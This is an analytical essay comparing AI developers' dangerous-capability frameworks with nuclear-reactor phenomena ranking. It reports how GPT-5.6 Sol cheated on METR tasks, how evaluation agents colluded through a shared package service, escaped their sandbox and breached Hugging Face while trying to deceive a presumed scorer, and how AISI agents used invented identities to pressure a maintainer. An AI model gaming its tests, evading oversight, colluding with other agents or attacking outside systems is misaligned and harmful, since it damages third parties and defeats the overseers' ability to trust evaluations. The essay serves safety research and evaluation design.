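OpenAI does test for some of them. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' safety tests found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for sandbagging. Its testing for autonomy looked weaker in July 2025, when the commentary *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for apparently not measuring autonomy, even though it appeared to be the main capability that would trigger safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend).

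### Precaution as an answer to ignorance

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI defines a model as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated ChatGPT agent as High even though it wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It did better than any earlier model at finding errors in published protocols, but stayed below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, an outside group, gave it ten questions that depend on a thorough search of the literature, chosen because an earlier model, o3, usually failed them. ChatGPT agent answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked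 seven specialists to each spend three to five hours testing a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI based its decision on small improvements adding up. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was slightly better. A company that waited for one model to make a clear jump could cross the threshold without noticing.

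*Risky Business*, from the nuclear and biological security non-profit NTI, praised the decision as the kind of precaution emerging technologies need. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI took the same precaution for GPT-5 and described the missing evidence in almost the same words. Other companies also act before they are certain. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added a new set of capability levels in some areas.

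OpenAI was right, by the logic of danger B, to take the precaution while it had no better test. But once the safeguards are in place, the release no longer depends on what a better test would show, so the company has less reason to pay for a study. The pessimistic assumptions in older reactor calculations had a similar effect.

OpenAI's later decisions about Astra show both outcomes. In cybersecurity, more tests settled OpenAI's doubt within four weeks. Help Net Security reported that the company was following the approach it had used for biology in 2025. In biology, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High on provisional evidence, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. Two of the four question sets it used for Astra, with expert scores of 54% and 80%, dated back to the ChatGPT agent assessment. Cyber specialists can attack a browser in a test and see whether they get in. Getting a comparable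 answer in biology takes months of laboratory work, so a precaution is more likely to become permanent there.

A permanent precaution isn't necessarily a mistake, because the safeguards may do little harm compared with a pandemic. But they block research and take up specialists' time reviewing flagged requests. These burdens recur with each release, so an answer that holds for several releases is worth more than the single-release calculation suggests, though an answer of "not dangerous" may hold only until the next model.

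### Confidence statements

Developers also express uncertainty in words and error margins. OpenAI says it treats the result of any single attempt to measure a model's full ability as a lower bound, because users may find better ways to elicit it. This caution is reasonable, but it applies to every test in every area, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI understands its model's ability in biology better than its ability in hacking.

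For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI calculated error margins from how much the score varied between attempts at the same problems. Suppose a model always solves the same four problems out of ten. The margin around its score of 40% would be tiny, even though ten other problems might have given 20% or 70%. OpenAI acknowledges that its margins can be too narrow for this reason, especially on small question sets. The margins also don't show whether the questions predict what a novice could do at a laboratory bench, which is the larger gap in knowledge.

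These doubts can still affect the verdict, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were. The group can also order a deeper investigation. But if a model's automated test scores stay below their warning levels, the group may conclude the model hasn't reached the threshold and recommend no further action. The framework has no separate step for assessing how much those tests could have revealed.

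### Does "measurable" favour the dangers that developers already understand?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the company can measure it and other conditions are met. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". Regular testing therefore goes to areas where tests already work well. A reactor panel does roughly the opposite, giving an important phenomenon higher priority for new experiments when specialists understand it poorly.

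OpenAI would probably answer that its Research Categories exist for this purpose. It says that some capabilities "need more research and threat modeling" before it can measure them rigorously, and that it is investing in that work now. Several of its planned responses don't require a good measurement. It can assume a cautious upper bound if it suspects sandbagging, and it trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests without having a threshold for them. Its 2026 governance framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are outside its Tracked Categories.

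A good mathematical argument also supports OpenAI's side. Suppose the test in the invented example never raises a false alarm but misses one dangerous model in five. For danger B, a clean result would leave a one-in-six probability that the danger is real, and so an expected harm of 10. The precaution also costs 10, so the test is worth nothing. For danger A, the same test is still worth 1.44. A poorly understood danger may deserve a test more than a familiar one, but only if the test is good enough, and when it isn't, poor understanding is usually the reason.

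This supports keeping an unreliable test out of release decisions, but it doesn't justify neglecting the work that would make the test reliable. A developer setting a threshold should require a sound measurement, while a developer dividing a research budget should treat the lack of a sound measurement as a reason to consider spending more. OpenAI's criterion is sensible for thresholds, but the company hasn't published a rule for dividing its research budget. A company can also test regularly without a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic ran extensive cyber tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 although its policy set no formal cyber threshold at any level.

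The criterion can also delay the development of mature tests. Testers learn how to measure a capability partly by running crude tests and finding out what went wrong, and they run fewer of these if they wait for a mature test.

### How much the biology trial settled

Whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory is among the most important questions for the biological thresholds. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, very few novices finished the core tasks with or without AI, although the pooled results suggested a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it had little chance of detecting one.

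The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Specialists and skilled forecasters, asked separately, expected 12% and 27%, or about 9 and 21 people. Only 5 people in the internet group and 4 in the AI group finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it could easily have missed a useful amount of help.

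Other measurements were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. In molecular cloning, which involves assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group first requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones.

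Some of the results make it hard to say what a determined attacker could do. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. Yet people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so the trial doesn't show that extra effort would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, and that better training might change this. They warn against using the results to estimate worst-case risk, partly because specialised biology tools have improved since the trial.

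The knowledge rating depends on the exact question. A medium rating seems fair for whether mid-2025 models gave novices a large boost on individual laboratory tasks, because the data make an improvement of more than about 2.6-fold unlikely. The rating should be low for whether AI helps a novice finish the whole sequence. It should also be low for what Astra could do for a persistent attacker, since the trial tested neither Astra nor persistent attackers.

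Whether medium knowledge is enough depends on the developer's threshold. If the smallest improvement that mattered were tenfold, the trial would settle the question for the models and novices it tested, but it would leave the question open if a 1.5-fold improvement mattered. Hong and colleagues point out that the field hasn't agreed on how much help counts as meaningful. Part of what is unknown is therefore where to set the threshold, which another trial wouldn't resolve.

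### Three values for one model

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks to measure how long each task is. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A long horizon suggests that a model could take over substantial parts of AI research, so the measure is relevant to OpenAI's self-improvement threshold.

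METR (2026) had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, because Sol often cheated. In one task, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Its estimate for Sol changed enormously depending on how it counted the cheating attempts.

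| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. Each treatment also measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure measures how well Sol works within the rules, and probably understates what it could do if it tried to solve the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives finding a loophole the same credit as doing the work, although a loophole in a test may not exist in a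 real research project.

METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference is reasonable, but it protects less well against a model that breaks the trend, which is when a threshold is most needed.

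In an earlier report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step along the existing trend. A panel could reasonably rate that knowledge as high for this decision, since the whole range fits the conclusion. Knowledge of Sol's time horizon should be rated low, though medium is defensible for whether Sol could automate AI research, because of the other evidence. A register that recorded only "threshold not reached" would contain the same entry for both models.

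The next steps also differ between the two models. METR had little reason to repeat its measurement of Codex-Max. For Sol, it had reason to close the loopholes in its tasks, try different instructions (which METR thinks can affect how often a model cheats) and build longer tasks. Some of the missing knowledge would be harder to get. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. METR says that nobody can check for this with an ordinary pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

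### What a score would add to a good explanation

METR's account of Sol is far more informative than a score of "low". It gives the values, the reason they differ and the evidence METR used instead. Someone deciding whether to release Sol should read it, and a developer that replaced it with a three-level score would lose that information.

The score is more useful to someone comparing Sol with ten other problems. The ratings below use the nuclear panels' scales and are based on the published evidence. No panel has assigned them, and another reader could justify different ones.

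| Question | Published conclusion | Importance | Knowledge level | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did mid-2025 models greatly help novices with single laboratory tasks? | Modest benefit | High | Medium | A repeat with current models |
| Does AI help novices finish the whole sequence? | No significant difference | High | Low | A longer trial, after a larger pilot to find the right difficulty |
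| How long a software task can Sol complete? | No robust value | High | Low | Longer tasks with fewer loopholes |
| Could Sol fully automate AI research? | Below the Critical threshold | High | Medium | Direct tests of research work |

A funder who read only the published conclusions would find no report of a model crossing a dangerous threshold, and might not fund any of this work. But the knowledge column shows that two of the reassuring or inconclusive answers are based on very little evidence.

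Scoring knowledge separately also has problems. Developers who rate their own knowledge might write "medium" to avoid paying for a study, or "low" to put off an unwelcome conclusion. A rating can also go out of date as soon as a new model appears. If equally qualified specialists would give different ratings, sorting by them could be little better than sorting at random. Requiring a reason for each rating would make some of these faults easier to spot, and it would add little work because developers already write most of this explanation in their safety documents.

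OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can currently recommend no further action when a model's automated scores stay below their warning levels. OpenAI could connect the knowledge score to this decision by removing that option for any important capability whose knowledge score is low. The group would then have to order a deeper investigation or publish its reason for not doing so.

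## Which dangers each method would miss

A developer can set a threshold only for a danger it has thought to model, and a panel can rate its knowledge only of phenomena on its list. Two incidents in July 2026 provide a check on both methods. In cyber evaluations at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents went beyond their tasks and acted against outside systems and people. Both organisations were testing for cyber skill, which nearly every list of dangers includes, but neither expected what the agents would do with that skill during the test.

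### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to write a working attack on it, then prove the attack succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full cyber ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept it off the internet and out of contact with the others.

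The sandboxes did share one service, which supplied software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task used this service to leave messages where other agents could find them. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on Sol.

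In the attack described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service, found Hugging Face credentials already exposed online, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and connected the two the next day.

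Impossible tasks contributed heavily to this. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR and OpenAI explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that they hardly needed solutions, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. METR concludes that the attack grew out of this work, and that its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer operated rather than to steal answers. As METR understands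 it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to evade.

The two explanations have different implications for testers. If the agents attacked to get the answers, protecting the answers better would remove much of the reason to attack. If they attacked to find out how they would be scored, similar behaviour could appear in any hard task with a hidden scorer.

METR's explanation is better supported, because it draws on the messages and also on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had only six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on Sol. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

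METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the results to help the group. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) had suggested instead that the agents may not have regarded their work as cheating. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some agents had earlier risked failing their own tasks by running experiments just to get information for the others. A threat model in which each agent tries to maximise its own score would not have predicted this.

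### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI had a similar problem later the same month, on a much smaller scale. To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, it carried out a total of 122 runs with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so no agent had to escape from anything. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

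| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

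Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and some agents built on what others had left. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs, but this is weak evidence that they reliably do so. If each run had an independent 6% chance of an out-of-bounds action, all 44 would still be clean about 7% of the time.

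AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

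### What developers had chosen to test

Developers had used their method to choose the right capability to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had tracked cyber skill since before 2026, with thresholds and a set of tests. An evaluation like ExploitGym is a natural choice under a threat model in which the main obstacle is being able to write a working attack. The incident confirmed that the agents could do this, and it was more convincing evidence than a benchmark score could be.

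The frameworks dealt less directly with the other contributing factors. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, without thresholds. The safeguards category mentions collusion, but mainly between a model and the models that monitor it. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework added tiers for loss of control, most of them labelled exploratory. Developers had also begun to test for some forms of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sandbagging, and Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

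METR's evaluation of Sol in June 2026 came closest to a public warning. It recorded cheating, but the cheating mattered there mainly because it made the estimate of Sol's time horizon unreliable. Cheating had no threshold of its own, so a high rate did not require OpenAI to act.

Safeguards also depended on where a model was running. OpenAI's framework required protection against a highly capable cyber model's own misbehaviour when the company used it widely internally. In practice, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly when employees used coding agents, and much less during training and evaluation. The model behind most of the attack was among OpenAI's most capable, but it was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and it was running in an evaluation, where there were the fewest safeguards.

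After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It measures *propensity*, or what a model tends to do, whereas a capability test measures what a model can do. In preliminary results, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. Changing the instructions doesn't remove a model's knowledge of hacking, so a capability test alone would have missed most of the difference in danger between the two settings.

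The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to the frameworks, even if it falls outside their definitions, because agents that can get out of a test environment weaken every other test that a developer relies on, including those for severe harms. OpenAI could fairly say that its framework was never meant to catch an incident of this size. Even its governance framework, which has the lower threshold, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and nothing in the published accounts of the break-in comes near that.

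### An illustrative ranking table

A ranking panel would have started from an outcome. The table below uses the nuclear panels' scales, with an unauthorised action on an outside system as the figure of merit. The ratings are only illustrative. No panel has assigned them, and hindsight has affected them because the rows come from incidents that have already happened.

| Phenomenon | Importance | Knowledge level, June 2026 | Document that supports the knowledge level | Did OpenAI have a threshold? |
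|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at finding vulnerabilities | High | High | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), which tracks cyber skill as an area with mature tests | Yes |
| Pursuit of the score over the task's intent | High | Medium | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), which recorded frequent cheating | No |
| Coordination among agents | High | Low | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's risk report (July 2025), which tested collusion in fraud but assigned no risk zone | No |
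| Mistaking a real system for a test target | Uncertain | Low | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has no entry for it | No |

Some of these ratings are easy to dispute. A panellist could rate knowledge of cyber skill as medium because OpenAI was still measuring the research model when the attack began. Pursuit of the score is rated medium because researchers had known for years that models exploit flaws in their scoring, but had little evidence of how far outside a test a model would go to do it.

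The importance of the last row remains uncertain even after the incidents. If an agent mistakes a real company for part of an exercise, it might attack the company without any inclination to break rules, and clearer labelling would help a great deal. In METR's account, however, the agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. AISI says it has mixed evidence on whether agents understood that they were acting in the real world. As in the fire study, an "uncertain" rating calls for an exploratory experiment. Inside a sealed network, testers could give agents targets that are plainly fictional, plainly off limits or ambiguous, and see whether the agents behave differently.

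The NRC's broad priority rule would put the second and third rows first for research. The narrower rule, which requires low knowledge, would put only coordination first. Cyber skill, the one row with a threshold, would come after both rows. OpenAI still needed to test cyber skill for release decisions, but the ranking would have given it a reason to spend its next research money on something else.

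Hindsight makes the table look better than a real one would have. It has only four rows, all relevant, while the reactor panel's table for normal operation alone had 26. A panel in June 2026 might have added 30 other phenomena, from weak passwords to how long an agent can run, and ranked coordination as medium.

The choice of outcome benefits from hindsight too. A panel asked about cyber risk in early 2026 might well have chosen damage to critical infrastructure by a malicious user as its figure of merit, which would have made cheating on tests look almost irrelevant.

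Ranking phenomena one at a time also makes it hard to see dangers that arise from combinations. OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their tasks. Coordination between models is often harmless or useful without the other two factors, and OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. A panel could rank coordination separately for agents with solvable and unsolvable tasks, as the reactor panel did for high and low pressure, but someone would first have to suspect that the difference mattered.

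### Warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before the incident. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking others for a file. By 26 May an internal team had observed an agent using the resulting message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff investigated and linked it to ExploitGym agents using the package service to communicate and reach other systems, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day.

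Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents were not aware that the board existed or that the messages were significant. So at least part of the failure was poor communication inside the company rather than a failure to imagine the danger.

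A ranking table might have helped here. If the people on call had known of an entry rating coordination as important and poorly understood, they would have had a reason to report the board to someone senior. A simple rule could do the same with less work. OpenAI is now writing one that will define how staff must respond to signs such as unauthorised coordination between agents.

### Gaps and overlap in public benchmarks

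A tester who relied on public question sets would have had even less warning. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks with the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that the EU code of practice associates with systemic risk. The researchers checked an AI model's classifications against those of experts on a sample of 597 questions, then had the model classify every question.

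| Capability or propensity in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) | More than 100,000 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
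| AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Failing to coordinate, or conflicting, with other AI systems | 0 |

The researchers' sample is too narrow to support their conclusion that evaluation as a whole neglects the most serious dangers. The six benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. One, consisting largely of exam questions, supplies 59% of the total. None is a developer's or an institute's own test for dangerous capabilities, such as AISI's set of tasks on self-replication. The result does show that a company could not meet its duties under the code by citing its scores on these public benchmarks.

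The counts for rare categories are also less certain than they look. The collection has only 31 cyber questions, so the sample that the experts checked would contain about 0.1 cyber questions on average. The good overall agreement between the experts and the AI model is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model classifies cyber questions correctly.

A large number of questions can also be misleading. The researchers calculate that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, because they count hallucination and bias as parts of it. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions, included because a wrong answer would be a false statement. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation itself.

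Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily add coverage, because they may measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 models. Two of the four authors work at AISI. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For safety benchmarks, it gives the probability that a model responds to a prompt in the way the benchmark rewards:

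*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If *a* is 2 and ability is one unit above difficulty, the probability rises to 88%.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the eight sets of estimates. Three factors explained 77% of the variance between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The ability estimates for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the benchmarks for harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so either set accounts for about 79% of the variance in the other. A developer that ran both would learn little more about how its model compares with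 others than if it ran only one.

The benchmarks' labels did not reliably show which ones overlapped. Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, grouped with a benchmark of truthfulness rather than with HarmBench. A benchmark for excessive caution rewards models for answering innocent requests that look harmful. It measured nearly the same thing as the refusal benchmarks in reverse, so a model can improve on one kind by getting worse on the other.

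Because of this overlap, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. Developers could spend the savings on testing for dangers that no benchmark covers. All eight benchmarks score written replies to prompts rather than what an agent does with tools over several hours, so even the complete set would have revealed nothing about a message board.

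The same technique could hide a new danger if testers applied it carelessly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model got the same result, because such prompts can't help to compare models. But every model would also get the same result on prompts that test for a dangerous behaviour no current model shows. Testers who want early warning have to keep those prompts, even though the results look uninformative until a model first shows the behaviour.

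### Can a panel rank what nobody has thought of?

Supporters of the AI developers' method can object that a ranking panel can rank only the phenomena that someone has proposed. The reactor panel's record partly supports this objection. The panel added some phenomena only at its second meeting, had to make up a design for the hydrogen plant, and left leaks of water and steam out of its collective ranking. A reactor developer that later chose a design with a high-pressure steam generator would have had no agreed ranks for accidents involving such leaks.

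AI developers change their designs far more often than reactor designers do. A panel that met in 2025 would probably have ranked the behaviour of single agents. Much of that ranking would have been out of date once developers launched thousands of agents on shared services.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because people had already considered coordination between AI systems by June 2026. The EU code lists collusion between AI systems as a propensity to consider, and the Shanghai laboratory had tested a form of it a year earlier. A panel that went through published lists would have found it. But those lists did not describe the form it took, in which agents gave up their own chances of success to help a group of strangers attack a third party.

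Operating records helped the reactor panel identify failures that nobody would have thought of, such as the stuck shutdown balls at Fort St. Vrain. The closest equivalent for AI would be logs of earlier training and evaluation runs, and in June 2026 the most useful of these were inside OpenAI. A panel of outside experts without access to them would have known about Sol's cheating from METR's evaluation, but not about the notes that agents had been leaving since May. Access to the records probably matters more for finding such dangers than the choice between ranking and threat modelling.

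Each method still has blind spots. A threat model starts from a harm and whoever might cause it, so it can leave out a tendency, such as cheating, that affects every kind of test but has no obvious attacker or victim. A ranking panel could easily include such a tendency, but it takes the scenario as given. If that scenario were "a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital", the panel could rank every relevant phenomenon correctly and never consider an attack by the developer's own test agents.

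### Open-ended testing

One remedy is open-ended testing, in which testers put a model in varied situations and look for behaviour they haven't specified in advance. The EU code already requires some of it. After the incident, OpenAI said it would use alignment audits to find failures that its existing evaluations and graders might miss.

Testers can begin with records they already have. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, just counting unauthorised messages between agents would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kinds, such as passing on data that agents shouldn't have shared, because the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

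New tests need enough agents and enough time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in a thousand discovers a hidden way to communicate. A tester who runs 100 agents has about a 10% chance of seeing this. A developer who launches 20,000 can expect about 20 to discover it, and the first agent to do so can tell others. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, so short tests would have understated the problem.

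The conditions that make such tests informative also make them dangerous. AISI's evaluation was close to an open-ended test in practice, since agents had a hard goal, internet access and few instructions about what to avoid. This led them to try to deceive real people. AISI now intends to require a justification for internet access, limit that access more finely and monitor evaluations as they run. These controls will make the tests somewhat less realistic.

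Reading the results is also difficult. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, and its AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data in an early draft, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Automated monitoring would reduce this work. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next failure may look different.

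An open-ended test that finds no problems is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what share of the possible failures it covered. OpenAI could not use the result to show that a model is below a threshold, and a ranking panel could not use it to raise a knowledge level very far. A surprising result is much more useful, provided that someone has to act on it. A developer would then ask which routes to serious harm the new behaviour opens and whether it needs a threshold. A panel would add a row to its table, with low knowledge and an importance rank of "uncertain" until an experiment settles the rank.

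Either procedure could have been applied to the notes that agents left in May 2026. Both would have led to much the same experiment, in which many agents with unsolvable tasks share a service on a network with no outside access.

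## How far can expert rankings be trusted?

Before a company ran that experiment, someone would have to judge that coordination between agents was important enough to justify the cost. Threat modelling and phenomena ranking both depend on judgements like this, and a second group of equally qualified people might judge differently. Reactor panels publish enough detail for outsiders to check their judgements. The NRC's 2007 report on gas-cooled reactors, for example, includes each panellist's votes as well as the ranks the panel agreed on.

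### A split vote on cavity air

The phenomena the panel highlighted included the movement of air in the cavity around the reactor vessel after the helium stops circulating. Eight panellists rated how well engineers understand this air flow. Two chose high, three medium and three low. On the NRC's scale, high means at least 70% of complete knowledge and low means no more than 30%.

The panel's collective rank was low. According to the report, the panel averaged its ranks and often reached a consensus, but no formula is given. The table shows the average for five of the votes, counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. The panel used an asterisk to mark a close decision.

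| Phenomenon and score | High | Medium | Low | Average | Collective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air circulation in the cavity, knowledge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.88 | Low |
| Coolant that bypasses the core, knowledge | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.57 | Low* |
| Annealing of the fuel blocks, importance | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | Medium* |
| Heat conduction in the reflector, importance | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 | High |
| Heat radiated by the core barrel, importance | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2.67 | High* |

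Both average knowledge ranks round to medium, but the panel's collective rank was low. The panellists may have been persuaded by arguments made after they filled in their own tables, or they may have chosen the lower rank out of caution. The report doesn't give the reason.

The panel could note a minority view in the column of reasons, as it did for bypass flow. For cavity air, the column gives three reasons for a low rank, such as a lack of applicable data, but nothing from the two panellists who voted high. The entry has no asterisk either, so someone who read only the collective table would assume the panel had agreed.

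Splits this wide were common. The panel collectively ranked 20 phenomena in its general table for a loss of forced circulation. On 13 of them, at least one panellist rated knowledge high while another rated it low. Only one phenomenon, annealing, received both high and low votes for importance. This comparison somewhat overstates agreement on importance, because the panel had little reason to list unimportant phenomena. Still, the experts in this table agreed least on knowledge, the score that phenomena ranking would add to AI developers' current practice.

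### Who was in the room

The panel met three times, and only three of its eleven members attended every meeting. It ranked air entry and the losses of forced circulation at the second meeting and everything else at the third. Two specialists in reactor physics attended only the third. One member's substitute at the first meeting helped choose the phenomena but didn't rank them.

Absence may have affected the votes. In the table for air entering the reactor, six phenomena each received a single vote of low importance, all from the same panellist. According to the attendance list, that panellist attended the first and third meetings but missed the one that dealt with air. The low votes may have been right, since panellists sometimes took an accident's expected frequency into account, and someone who considered large air leaks very improbable could reasonably rank everything about them low.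 But the others couldn't question the absent panellist's reasoning at the meeting where they settled the ranks.

The number of votes used for each rank also depended on attendance. Only six panellists voted on the failure of the heat exchanger that links the reactor to the hydrogen plant. With six voters, changing one vote from high to low lowers the average by a third of a point, which is often enough to change the rank.

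### What "30 percent of complete knowledge" can mean

To calculate one of the NRC's percentages, a panellist would need to know what complete knowledge contains, including the parts nobody has discovered, so the percentages are not really measurements.

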